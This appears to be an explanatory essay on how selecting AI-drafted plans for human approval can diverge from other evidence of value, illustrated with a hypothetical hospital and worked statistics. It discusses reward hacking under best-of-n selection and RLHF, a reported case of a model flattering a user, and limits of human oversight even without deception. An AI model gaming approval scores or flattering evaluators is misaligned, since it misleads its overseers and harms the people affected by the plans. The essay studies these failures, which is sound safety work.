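# When selecting plans for human approval leads away from other signs of what people value, and how to detect it

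## What it means to select plans for approval

Selecting plans for approval means producing several candidate plans and carrying out the one that the people in charge judge best. Committees have always worked this way, but a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, can now draft two hundred plans in an afternoon, and a second program can rank them before anyone reads them. People who choose plans this way assume, usually without saying so, that the plans they like best beforehand will also serve them best afterwards. Researchers in statistics and in AI safety (the study of how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it) have worked out conditions under which this assumption fails, and it can fail even when there is no lying.

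In a hypothetical hospital, emergency patients wait four hours on average, and five managers ask an AI system for ways to cut the wait. One proposal is to move an experienced nurse to the front desk so that blood tests can start before a doctor is free. Another is to open an evening clinic for minor injuries. Each proposal is a plan, a course of action that somebody judges before anyone carries it out. The managers are the evaluator, the person or group whose approval decides which plan the hospital uses. Their approval is the favourable judgement they form when they review the plan, here a mark out of ten. What the managers think a year later, with the new rota in force, is separate evidence and may contradict the mark.

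The managers would rather mark each plan's underlying value, which is how good the plan would really be for the people concerned, but no one observes this directly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) start from the same problem in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They imagine a large set of proposals, such as strategic plans, each with a true score that may be unknown, too slow to compute or impossible to put into words. People then use a substitute measure. For example, universities count citations because nobody can write down what makes a good scientist.

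A value signal is any observable evidence about underlying value. The hospital's value signals include approval, the waiting-time log and the number of patients who return within a week. Selection strength is how hard the hospital filters its plans for approval. Managers select more strongly when they take the best of four hundred drafts than when they take the best of four.

### How approval becomes a selecting force

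In the simplest case, a person reads a plan and chooses whether to approve it. Software developers do this daily with coding agents, AI systems that write and run code. *what is plan mode* (2025) describes one such agent, which writes its plan to a file, signals that the plan is ready, and leaves the user to review and approve it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of that company's agent reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for permission to take a single action. Users do screen plans, then, but approval is still a weak filter because about six plans in ten pass.

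Best-of-n selection is much stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as drawing n outputs independently from the same model, scoring each, and returning the one with the highest score. The number n is the selection strength. The procedure changes which output is returned, not the model itself. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques, with extra computation for a single answer. A customer of such a service may see one plan without learning how many others were rejected.

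Five managers cannot mark four hundred drafts, so somebody has to automate the marking. A reward model is a model that developers train to predict human ratings and then use in the raters' place. The usual training data are pairs: a person sees two responses and says which is better, and training adjusts the scores until they predict those choices. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two plans, the standard model puts the probability that a rater prefers a to b at

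1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

A one-point lead thus means that plan a would win about 73 per cent of comparisons, and a two-point lead about 88 per cent. The score means only this, so whether the blood tests would in fact start earlier affects it only as far as the raters could tell from the page. Lambert therefore treats even a nearly perfectly trained reward model as at best correlated with how well the final system serves its users.

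Approval also has an earlier effect, on which plans the AI system proposes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model by trial and error so that its outputs earn higher scores. Lambert reports that this training moves a model much farther from its starting point than best-of-n does, as measured by KL divergence, the usual measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. So even when a manager asks for and reads only one plan, the approval of many strangers has already shaped it, though the manager may believe that no selection has taken place.

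In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it flatter users so much that it endorsed one who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. Lambert attributes this to preference data, which can reward a supportive or confident manner over accuracy. That case was easy to spot, but the same fault in a hospital plan would be harder to notice because the plan would merely read well.

### Selection without deception

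Much of the worry about training AI systems for approval has been about deception. Deceived evaluators may approve more readily, so a system rewarded for approval may learn to deceive them. Charlie Steiner's essay *How to solve deception and still fail* argues that getting rid of deception would not make people's approval a sufficient check on quality. The essay considers a case in which people give an AI system plenty of detailed feedback, stay honestly informed about the consequences of its plans, and have the final say over which plans go ahead.

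Steiner's central claim is that the way people select AI-generated plans can separate their present approval from other evidence of their values, such as their behaviour, their considered reflection, the view of their community or their own later opinion, even when no one has deceived them. True statements in a well-chosen order can persuade people of too many things. This can happen without anything in the system intending it. Suppose that two hundred draft hospital plans contain the same accurate facts in different orders, and that managers tend to give higher marks when the benefits come on page one and the costs on page six. Selecting the draft with the highest mark will then tend to produce one in that order, even though no one chose the order to mislead.

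If well-informed people honestly approve of a plan, by what standard could it be bad? Steiner answers that human values are a set of abstractions that help describe how people act, decide, bargain with one another and reflect on themselves. Each of these gives a perspective on a person, and to call a plan bad is to say that it conflicts with what those perspectives reveal. He denies that he is appealing to some essence of goodness to which he has private access. Read this way, underlying value is more a summary of how a plan fares from all the perspectives than a hidden quantity, and the summary may be vague where they conflict. A disagreement between approval and another signal therefore does not settle which is wrong. If the managers like the evening clinic and the nurses dislike it, the nurses may be wrong.

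"Deception" is also hard to define. In the discussion under the essay, one commenter suggested that the owners of an honest and very capable AI system would begin by asking it which questions they would come to regret asking. Another replied that the idea of a system that never misleads anybody is incoherent, because every statement moves some of the listener's expectations towards the truth and others away from it. On this view, people can at most demand a system that avoids misleading them in ways they consider important, and such a system would already need a good grasp of what they value. If the reply is right, as it seems to be, a plan can pass an honesty test that defines deception narrowly and still be bad. Applying a definition broad enough to exclude every bad plan would mean solving the hospital's original problem.

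Steiner admits that his target is something of a strawman, since no faction in AI safety has a master plan of solving deception and then simply optimising for human approval. But he sees too much faith in human oversight in many quarters, for example in proposals to build a system that may well be dangerous and audit it before release. His main concern is superintelligent AI, and his essay offers an argument without measurements. The argument still applies to the hospital, where a process selects for the approval of an evaluator with blind spots. The size of the resulting gap at a hospital's selection strengths would have to be measured.

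### Three patterns

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who remarked about monetary economics that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A measure can stop being good in several ways, and the hospital would have to respond differently to each. The mildest is a shortfall, where the selected plans are good but less good than their approval suggests. Suppose the managers give the winning draft nine out of ten because they expect it to cut the average wait by an hour. It cuts the wait by 35 minutes, while a typical draft would have cut it by 15. Choosing by approval got the managers a better plan than a typical draft, but they still overestimated it. Khalaf and colleagues compare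 this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated the item's value. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that the evaluator has overrated the top-scoring plan. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found this effect in models that control robots. As the number of candidates (n) grew, best-of-n increasingly favoured those whose predicted scores were too optimistic.

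Decorrelation means that, among the selected plans, higher approval no longer goes with better results on another signal used as a check. Suppose the managers mark a hundred drafts and try out the ten favourites in ten similar departments. All ten shorten the wait, some by 25 minutes and some by 45, but the drafts with a mark of 9.5 do no better than those with 8.8. The marks were useful for screening out muddled and impractical drafts from the hundred, but they are no use for ranking the ten finalists.

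Decorrelation between a measure and the goal does not prove that selection is doing harm. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) consider the options that score above a cut-off, and study how the correlation between goal and measure and the average value of the goal change among those options as the cut-off rises. When the goal and the measure's error are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation falls to zero while the average goal rises without limit. They call this case benign. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier described a case in which the goal has a ceiling and the error follows an exponential distribution. Past a certain cut-off, the correlation is zero and the average goal stays flat, so further selection neither helps nor does damage. Managers who see zero correlation among the finalists therefore know that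 the scores cannot rank those finalists, but not whether a longer list of drafts would help.

Reversal is the pattern to fear, because selecting harder for approval makes the plans worse. When the managers choose from five drafts, the winners usually shorten the wait and change little else. When software gives them the top of five hundred, the winners tend to rely on sending patients home early. The drafts describe this openly, and they get higher marks because the effect on the wait looks excellent on paper. But the plans are actually worse, because more patients come back within the week, and sicker.

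Khalaf and colleagues call this phenomenon reward hacking and define it by a threshold in selection strength beyond which the true reward falls while the measured reward keeps rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that true reward rises and then falls under standard best-of-n as n increases. This is one of four courses that Khalaf and colleagues say true reward can take as selection strengthens: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and decline from the outset. Both papers concern automatic scores for the outputs of language models, so applying their findings to a committee of managers is an inference. It is reasonable if the committee uses a reward model to draw up its shortlist, and more speculative if its members read every draft themselves.

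Each pattern also takes different evidence to detect. The hospital can detect a shortfall by comparing what its managers expected of the selected plans with what those plans delivered. To detect decorrelation, it needs results from several highly rated plans, including some ranked second or tenth. Reversal concerns average results at different selection strengths, so one popular plan that ends badly does not establish it. The hospital would have to compare, over many rounds, the results of choosing the highest-rated of five plans with the results of choosing the highest-rated of five hundred.

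## Choosing the signals to compare with approval

Managers who give a plan nine out of ten are predicting how much people will like it. In *Miswanting*, Gilbert and Wilson (2006) describe wanting as a prediction of liking, and such predictions can be wrong. For example, someone may order a cheeseburger, get exactly what he expected, and find that he doesn't want to eat it. The managers have a harder prediction to make because they may never sit in the waiting room themselves, and are choosing for the patients and nurses who will live with the plan.

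To check the forecast, the hospital needs evidence from another source. It could look at measured results once the plan is in force, the preferences that people's behaviour implies, or how people feel from hour to hour. It could also ask for the managers' considered reflection, the judgement of a wider community, or the managers' approval a year later. All six are value signals, and each can be wrong. A plan can also change some of them without making anything better.

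### Choosing something and living with it

The case for looking beyond people's choices rests on a distinction between two meanings of "utility" that economists once made and later dropped. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call them decision utility and experienced utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in someone's decisions, which researchers infer from the person's choices. Experienced utility is the pleasure or pain the person feels, which is what Jeremy Bentham meant by the word. They imagine a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which shocks him whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They therefore have equal decision utility for him, although his gasp when he is shocked shows that their experienced utility differs. Approval reflects decision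 utility, because the managers are choosing among outcomes they have not lived through.

This split may have a basis in the brain. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) uses "wanting", in quotation marks, to mean the urge that a cue triggers, and "liking" to mean the pleasure reaction to the reward itself. "Wanting" depends on dopamine systems, while "liking" depends on a few small "hedonic hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat, which respond to opioids and some other chemicals but not to dopamine. Injections outside the hotspots can increase "wanting" while leaving "liking" unchanged or suppressing it. In one human study that Berridge cites, cocaine addicts worked for doses too low to produce any feeling they could report.

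The only finding that carries over to the hospital is that the effort people put into getting something is a poor measure of how much they enjoy it. A committee marking hospital plans is not driven by a cue, and Berridge himself distinguishes "wanting" from considered desire, which rests on memory and on expectations about what an act will bring. It would also be a mistake to equate "wanting" with decision utility, as *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)* does in its title, because "wanting" is only one of several causes of choices, and decision utility reflects all of them.

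The split is also disputed. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out Rolls's theory that a single specification of a reward explains both the work an animal does to get it and the emotion when it arrives. If Rolls is right, the dissociation is only apparent. People can still choose badly for themselves, because they also make mistakes of memory and forecasting, and the evidence for those mistakes comes from behaviour, not brain chemistry.

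### Measured results

Measured results are figures the hospital records after a plan takes effect, such as the average wait, the number of patients who return within a week, or nurses' sick days. The hospital keeps most of these records anyway, so they cost little. But it has to wait some months for them, and it needs to compare them with results from a similar department without the plan. Otherwise, it may attribute improvements to the plan that were caused by something else, such as a mild winter.

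The records are useful because they do not depend on anyone's opinion of the plan. Their main fault is that they leave out whatever the hospital does not count, such as whether patients understood what the doctor told them. A plan can also improve a recorded number without improving care. If the log measures the wait until a nurse first speaks to the patient, moving a nurse to the front desk will shorten the logged wait even if no blood test starts earlier. The hospital can guard against this by settling its definitions before anyone drafts a plan. It should also include at least one measure whose recording the plan's procedures do not affect, such as returns to any hospital in the region.

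### Preferences implied by behaviour

People also show what they prefer by what they do. Patients use the evening clinic or stay away, and nurses ask for front-desk shifts or trade them away. This evidence is easy to collect and available within weeks. The usual interpretation relies on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that people choose what they want.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, examine what happens when that assumption is false. In their example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping somebody will move the bowl. Kleinberg and colleagues apply this to online platforms, assuming that the platform wants only to make its users better off, so the misreading doesn't come from greed.

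In their model a user has an impulsive self and a considered self, and views items one after another. Each item is worth v on average to the considered self, and the time it takes would have been worth W elsewhere. After each item the considered self still wants more with probability q. Each item also has a probability p of pulling the impulsive self straight on to the next, whether or not the considered self has had enough. The user's expected gain S and the expected number of items viewed T are then

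S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

as long as S is positive. If S would be negative, the user stays away altogether. The first term of each formula covers the stretch in which the user still wants to be there, and the second covers the stretch after that, when each item only costs time.

When v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.75 and there is no impulsive pull (p = 0), the user views four items on average and gains 4. If the platform changes its content so that p rises to 0.5, the user views five items and gains 3. If it instead improves the content so that q rises to 0.8 while p stays at 0, the user also views five items but gains 5. A platform that measures only the length of the visit cannot tell these two changes apart. With q at 0.75, raising p from 0 to 0.8 doubles the visit from four to eight items and reduces the gain to zero. If p rises any further, the user quits, apparently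 without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the value that maximises viewing always leaves the user with a gain of zero.

This result comes from a model, not from measurements of a real platform, but it shows why a full evening clinic is ambiguous. Patients may need it, or they may come because it is open and near the car park. A plan can also fill the clinic by closing the daytime alternative. Behaviour is better evidence when people have a real choice and know what the options are like. If the hospital doubts that patients had such a choice or knew the options, it can interview a small sample of them, since Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a little data of another kind can help to tell the cases apart.

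### Felt experience

Kahneman and colleagues call the pleasure or distress of a moment instant utility, and they measure it by asking people at the time. Participants in one study reported how they felt by moving a sliding knob while they watched films, and patients in another rated their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy. For longer periods, researchers give people a beeper that prompts them to record how they feel.

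To get from moments to a whole episode, Kahneman and colleagues propose three conditions. Adding a stretch that feels neither good nor bad should not change the total. Improving any moment should never lower the total. And replacing one part of the episode with a better part should raise it. Together with a technical assumption of continuity, these conditions imply that the total is a sum over time:

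total utility = ∫ f(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is instant utility at time t and f is a rising function with f(0) = 0. Duration therefore counts in full, and the order of events does not count at all.

People do not remember an experience as the sum of its moments, so a next-day questionnaire would be much cheaper but could give a different result. In the colonoscopy study, the average of the pain at the worst moment and during the last moments correlated at 0.67 with patients' overall rating of the procedure. The procedure's duration, which varied widely around a mean of 23 minutes, correlated at only 0.03. In an experiment with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for half of them. The extra minute was unpleasant, though milder for many than what had come before, and the patients who had it remembered the whole procedure as less bad.

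In another experiment, 32 people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. They also did a longer trial, which began with the same 60 seconds and continued for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69 per cent chose the longer one.

Suppose one emergency patient waits two hours at a discomfort of 4, and another waits the same two hours plus a third at a discomfort of 2. Total discomfort is 8 for the first patient and 10 for the second. But if patients judge the wait by the average of its worst and last moments, the scores are 4 and 3, so the second patient suffers more and yet rates the hospital higher. A plan that lengthened every wait but ended it in a pleasant side room might therefore do well on the questionnaire. It is uncertain whether the effect would hold for a three-hour wait, since Kahneman and colleagues studied short episodes in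 which people were passive, and they warn that the exact pattern may be specific to such cases.

The hospital could avoid part of the problem by asking a small sample of patients to rate their discomfort every fifteen minutes. Paying someone to hand out the tablet computers makes this more expensive than a questionnaire, but the results start coming in as soon as the plan is running. For staff, who experience the plan over months, the hospital could use the day reconstruction method, which Kahneman and Sugden (2005) consider in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*. In this method, people go back over the previous day and say how each part of it felt.

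Even perfect reports of feeling would miss some of what people value. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) argues that summing feelings over time works only if the measurement captures everything relevant about each moment and the episode is independent of whatever comes before or after it, and that such episodes may be hard to find. A wait in an emergency department doesn't qualify, because an hour in a comfortable chair counts as a good hour even if the patient's appendix is about to burst. Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, argues on theoretical grounds that "liking" is only a preliminary estimate of what something is worth in the long run, and that it can be cancelled. A plan can also change reported feelings without changing medical care. New chairs and a television would make patients more comfortable, but that comfort would not be evidence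 that they see a doctor sooner.

### The evaluators' later approval

A year on, the hospital can ask the same five managers what they now think. This takes one meeting, and it is appealing because the same people are judging with more knowledge. Developers have tried to train AI systems on judgements made with hindsight. But a plan can alter these judgements in ways unrelated to its merits.

Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective Forecasting*, report that people are often happier with choices they cannot undo. Someone who buys a sweater they cannot return has a stronger motive to make the best of it than someone who can take it back, and does so mostly without noticing. If one hospital plan knocks down the old triage room and another tries out a new rota for three months, the managers may come to like the demolition more merely because it is permanent. People who have reconciled themselves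 to a bad outcome also sometimes attribute their contentment to a wise outside agent, so the managers may wrongly credit the AI system that drafted the plan.

Later approval can also fall for reasons unrelated to the plan's quality. People tend to overestimate how strong their future feelings will be and how long they will last, which Wilson and Gilbert call the impact bias. College students predicted that being assigned to a desirable or an undesirable dormitory would greatly affect their happiness, but a year later the two groups were almost equally happy. People make this mistake partly because they think about a single event and forget how much else will be going on, and partly because they get used to things faster than they expect. So the managers may become less enthusiastic even if the wait is still 35 minutes shorter than before.

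The wording of the question also matters. *Frontostriatal pathways gate processing of behaviorally relevant reward dimensions* reports an experiment in which people rated how much they wanted and liked everyday items, before and after a game in which they won half of them. Ratings of wanting dropped for the items they had won and stayed the same for the items they had lost. A manager who already has the new rota may say she no longer wants it much only because she has it. It would be better to ask whether she would choose it again over the old one.

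### Reflection and the judgement of others

Considered reflection is what the managers conclude after taking time to look for objections and compare alternatives. It takes a few days, and it is the only one of the six signals that they can supply entirely by themselves before the hospital commits to a plan.

The evidence on whether reflection helps is mixed, and much seems to depend on how people reflect. When Kahneman and colleagues described a shorter and a longer painful episode side by side, almost everybody chose the shorter, although most people got this wrong when they judged such episodes one at a time. Wilson and Gilbert report that football fans who first thought about what else would be occupying them made more moderate forecasts of how a win or a loss would affect their happiness. But Berridge cites evidence that thinking too much about a feeling and trying to put it into words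 can distort it, and that people asked to explain a choice may invent false reasons. Comparing plans side by side therefore looks more promising than asking each manager to explain in writing why she likes the winning plan.

Whatever format the reflection takes, the managers reflect on the same pages they approved, so they may overlook the returning patients if the draft left them out. The plan can also affect the standard they apply. Steiner imagines an auditor who finds some details of a plan so intriguing that he reconsiders his criteria for judging plans. Writing down what a good plan must achieve before seeing any drafts would make the managers less susceptible to this.

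The judgement of a community comes from other people, here the nurses, patients, ambulance crews and nearby family doctors. Getting it takes some weeks and costs more than a meeting. Its value depends on what these people know that the managers do not, and outsiders who only imagine the plan may know very little. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) describes two mistakes people make when they judge the happiness of someone with incurable blindness. They ask how they themselves would feel, and they imagine becoming blind rather than being blind. A manager who imagines working nights at the front desk could make both mistakes, which a nurse who has done it for six months would avoid.

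Agreement between groups can mislead too, because the groups may make the same mistake. In the colonoscopy study, the physicians' ratings of discomfort correlated at 0.67 with the patients' own, but both groups ignored duration. When the researchers asked the physicians whether the patient should have had more anaesthetic, their answers correlated at only 0.05 with the length of the procedure. A third group that judged the same way would not have exposed this shared error. A plan can also change who belongs to the community. If the nurses who hated the new rota have left by the time of the survey, the survey will miss their objections.

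### What makes an approved plan bad?

If the hospital collects several of these signals and they conflict with the managers' judgement, the managers can fairly ask why anyone should trust the signals instead. Researchers often settle such questions by stipulating an answer. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered self's preferences as the person's actual ones. Kahneman and colleagues say that felt experience is the measure only where a separate value judgement has made it relevant. Neither choice is unreasonable, but a manager who rejects either has not made a factual mistake.

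Ideal-adviser theories offer a principled answer. In the version that the philosopher Peter Railton set out in 1986, a person's good is what a fully informed and fully rational version of that person would want her actual self to want. Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids, which is why clear fluids are good for him. On this view, approval does make things good, provided the person approving knows enough.

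Steiner judges a plan from many perspectives at once and denies that any one signal has that authority. He treats informed approval as one of those perspectives.

In practice the two positions overlap a good deal. Both imply that the managers' present approval can be mistaken, and that the managers should find out about the returning patients before they choose. Both also imply that no fault is wholly undetectable. Steiner grants that if it is hard enough to see that something is wrong, then it is not wrong at all, and an ideal adviser could hardly object to a fault that full information would not reveal.

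Railton and Steiner disagree about whether any verdict is final. Railton would not have to accept the early-discharge plan even if the managers knew everything about it and still liked it, because his theory concerns what is good for a particular person, and the managers' informed approval does not settle what is good for the patients. A harder case is a patient who understands all the risks of going home early and prefers to go, although her behaviour, her feelings during the following week and her later opinion all count against it. If her information is complete and she is fully rational, Railton must say that going home is good for her. Steiner can say that the signals conflict, and that her informed preference does not automatically outweigh the others.

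Full information may not lead to one verdict. Two people who learned the same facts in different orders might end up wanting different things, and an ideal adviser would then have no single piece of advice to give. Steiner, meanwhile, needs to explain how much each signal counts. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes a plan can find some perspective from which it looks bad. He appeals to rules for combining the perspectives, but he wants people to judge those rules from many perspectives too, which mostly postpones the question.

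The hospital does not have to decide between them. If Railton is right, the other signals would become redundant once the managers and patients were fully informed, but nobody in a real hospital ever is, so the signals are still the best available evidence of what an ideal adviser would say. The hospital should therefore keep collecting them even if Railton's theory is true and the managers are well briefed.

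### Which signals to use

For the hospital, the six signals compare as follows. The delays and costs are rough guesses for this invented case.

| Signal | What the hospital would collect | Delay and cost | How it errs | How the plan could change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured results | Waiting times, returns to any hospital in the region | Months; cheap | Omits what nobody counts | By changing when the clock starts or stops |
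| Behaviour | Use of the evening clinic, shift swaps | Weeks; cheap | Impulse, habit or lack of choice can look like preference | By removing the alternatives |
| Felt experience | Discomfort ratings every fifteen minutes from a sample of patients | Weeks; moderate | Misses later medical consequences | By adding comfort without better care |
| Considered reflection | Side-by-side comparison against criteria written in advance | Days; cheap | Relies on the same pages as approval | By changing the managers' criteria |
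| Community judgement | Interviews with nurses, patients and ambulance crews | Weeks to months; moderate | Outsiders imagine badly, and groups can share errors | By driving away those who object |
| Later approval | The managers' marks after a year | A year; cheap | People get used to things and justify their choices | By being hard to undo |

A signal is more useful to compare with approval if its errors have different causes. The managers' approval goes wrong because they are judging a written page, imagining a future they have not lived through, and will not be the ones waiting. Their judgement on reflection has the same three causes of error. Their later approval avoids the first two, because they have by then seen the plan at work, but they are still not the ones waiting, and they now have a decision to defend. The judgement of nurses who have worked under the plan is more useful than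 either, though that of nurses who have only read it is hardly better than another manager's.

By this rule, the best pair is probably the regional record of returning patients and the discomfort ratings from the waiting room. Neither depends on how well the plan was written, and they have different weaknesses. If a plan sent patients home early, the discomfort ratings would improve because those patients would no longer be in the waiting room, but the record of returns would get worse.

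## How selection opens a gap: the arithmetic

The plans the hospital's managers liked best will almost certainly look less impressive by a second signal, such as the record of returning patients. Some of this gap comes from selecting plans by an imperfect measure, and would appear even if the managers had no bias and nobody had written the drafts to please them. Before the hospital treats a gap as a sign of trouble, it needs to know how large a gap selection produces by itself.

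### The best of many drafts

Let A be a plan's approval and V its underlying value, each measured in standard deviations above or below the average draft. Suppose that both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that their correlation is 0.5. Nobody observes V, so the 0.5 is an assumption. It implies

V = 0.5A + e

where e averages zero and is independent of A. A plan that stands one standard deviation above the average in approval therefore stands, on average, half a standard deviation above it in value. If the managers take the plan with the highest approval, they can expect the following.

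| Number of drafts | Mean approval of the winner | Mean value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

The middle column is the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution, and the last column is half of it. Stronger selection keeps improving the plans on average, but by less and less. The 900 extra drafts between the second and third rows add only 0.37 to value. Roughly one time in twelve, the winner out of a hundred drafts is worse than an average draft, so the hospital can learn very little from a single failure.

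This pattern is shortfall, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who take value estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is unbiased. As with the winner's curse, this happens because a plan that the managers happen to overrate is more likely to win.

When three options are equally good and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate exceeds the truth by 0.85 on average. This gap, the expected disappointment, shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than "The Optimizer's Curse" originally reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the mistake to their simulation. With true values one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22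 they had printed. At two units apart it is still 0.21, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 92 per cent of the time.

Suppose the drafts would actually cut the average wait by a mean of 15 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10, and the managers' forecasts have unbiased errors with a standard deviation of 17.3. Variances add (100 + 300 = 400), so the forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.5 with the true cuts. The draft with the highest forecast out of a hundred then has a forecast cut of about 65 minutes and a true cut of about 27.5.

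Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it. Here a quarter of the variance in forecasts (100 out of 400) comes from real differences between plans, so the managers should believe a quarter of the winner's apparent advantage:

15 + 0.25 × (65 − 15) = 27.5 minutes.

If every forecast is equally reliable, the correction lowers the managers' expectations but doesn't change their ranking of the plans. It can change their choice when some forecasts are less reliable than others. Suppose a familiar plan has a forecast of 45 minutes with an error of 10, and a novel one has a forecast of 60 with an error of 30. The corrected figures are 30 minutes for the familiar plan and 19.5 for the novel one.

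How realistic is a model of independent, normally distributed plans? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, argue from experiments with reward models that optimising against human preferences does resemble choosing among such values with the help of noisy comparisons. In their model, the true gain over an unselected output can never exceed

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

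Here σ is the spread of true values, K is the KL divergence between the selected and the original outputs, M is the number of comparisons that raters have made, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given request. With 1,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the gain cannot exceed about 2.5σ, however many drafts there are. With 10,000 comparisons, the limit is about 3.3σ. Even in this well-behaved case, a hospital that keeps adding drafts without adding comparisons eventually gains nothing from the extra drafts.

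### Why correlation falls among the finalists

Suppose next that the hospital compares approval with another signal S, say the relief that patients report in the waiting room, and that the two correlate at 0.6 across all drafts. If the managers keep only the top 1 per cent by approval, the correlation within that group is about 0.23. It falls only because selection has narrowed the range of approval, so the managers would be wrong to conclude that selection has broken the link between approval and relief.

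To see why, write S = rA + e, where r is the original correlation and both variables have a standard deviation of one. Selecting on A does nothing to e, whose variance remains 1 − r². It does reduce the standard deviation of A, to some fraction u of what it was. Among the selected plans the covariance of S and A is therefore ru², and the variance of S is r²u² + 1 − r². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the range-restriction formula:

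r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

For the top 1 per cent of a normal distribution, u is about 0.31, so r′ = 0.23. The same calculation gives these figures for other cut-offs.

| Share of drafts kept | Correlation of A and S among them | Mean of S among them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60 | 0 |
| Top 50% | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Top 10% | 0.29 | 1.05 |
| Top 1% | 0.23 | 1.60 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.19 | 2.02 |

As the correlation falls, the mean of S rises. At the 1 per cent cut-off, patients report relief 1.6 standard deviations above what an average draft would bring, so by this signal the selection has worked very well.

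The hospital should therefore compare the correlation among finalists with what the formula predicts, not with the original 0.6. A result of 0.2 would fit the model, but a clearly negative one would need another explanation, because in this model r′ can approach zero but never cross it. The correlation is hard to measure in a small group. To distinguish 0.23 from zero with reasonable reliability, the hospital would have to try out about 150 finalists. A difference in means is much easier to detect. Ten finalists and ten ordinary drafts would usually be enough to reveal a difference of 1.6 standard deviations.

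The formula assumes that S rises linearly with A and that the scatter around the line is the same at every level of A. Both assumptions may fail if the plans with the highest A are of a different kind from the rest.

### A high score for a worse plan

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, which can stand for three kinds of hospital plan. Of the drafts, 49 per cent move a nurse to the front desk, 49 per cent open an evening clinic, and 2 per cent send patients home early. Their true worth is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The score gives a weight of 0.6 to true worth and 0.4 to an irrelevant feature, perhaps how striking the plan looks on paper, on which the early-discharge plan gets full marks. The plans score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst plan scores slightly higher than the best.

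Gans uses the example to study RLHF. Before training, the average worth is 0.743. As the training pressure grows without limit, the average falls to 0.4, because the model ends up producing only the early-discharge plan.

Best-of-n reaches the same end by a different route. The early-discharge plan wins whenever at least one copy turns up among the n drafts, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The clinic wins only if every draft is a clinic plan, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. In all other cases the nurse plan wins. The expected worth is therefore

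0.4 + 0.5(0.98ⁿ) − 0.3(0.49ⁿ).

| n | Mean score | Chance that early discharge wins | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 2% | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 8% | 0.844 |
| 10 | 0.624 | 18% | 0.808 |
| 19 | 0.626 | 32% | 0.741 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 87% | 0.466 |

Worth peaks at four drafts, and with nineteen or more the managers would do better to pick a draft at random. This reversal does not show in the mean score.

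In the original mix of drafts, score and worth correlate at 0.88, far higher than the 0.5 in the normal model, where selection never did any harm. A hospital that validated its marks on a sample of ordinary drafts would have been very pleased with that correlation. But a sample of twenty would more often than not have contained no early-discharge plan.

### Where value starts to fall

What separates the two cases is how approval and value relate among the plans that selection favours. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove an exact version of this for a smooth form of selection. Give each plan a weight proportional to

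q · e^(ηA)

where q is its share of the original mix and η is the selection strength. At η = 0 nothing changes, and as η grows the weight moves towards the plans with the highest approval. Now increase η very slightly. Each plan's weight grows or shrinks in proportion to the difference between its approval and the current average. Average value therefore changes at the rate

d(mean V)/dη = Cov(V, A)

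with the covariance taken over the current, selected mix. Covariance and correlation have the same sign, so true value rises exactly as long as approval and value remain positively correlated under the selected mix.

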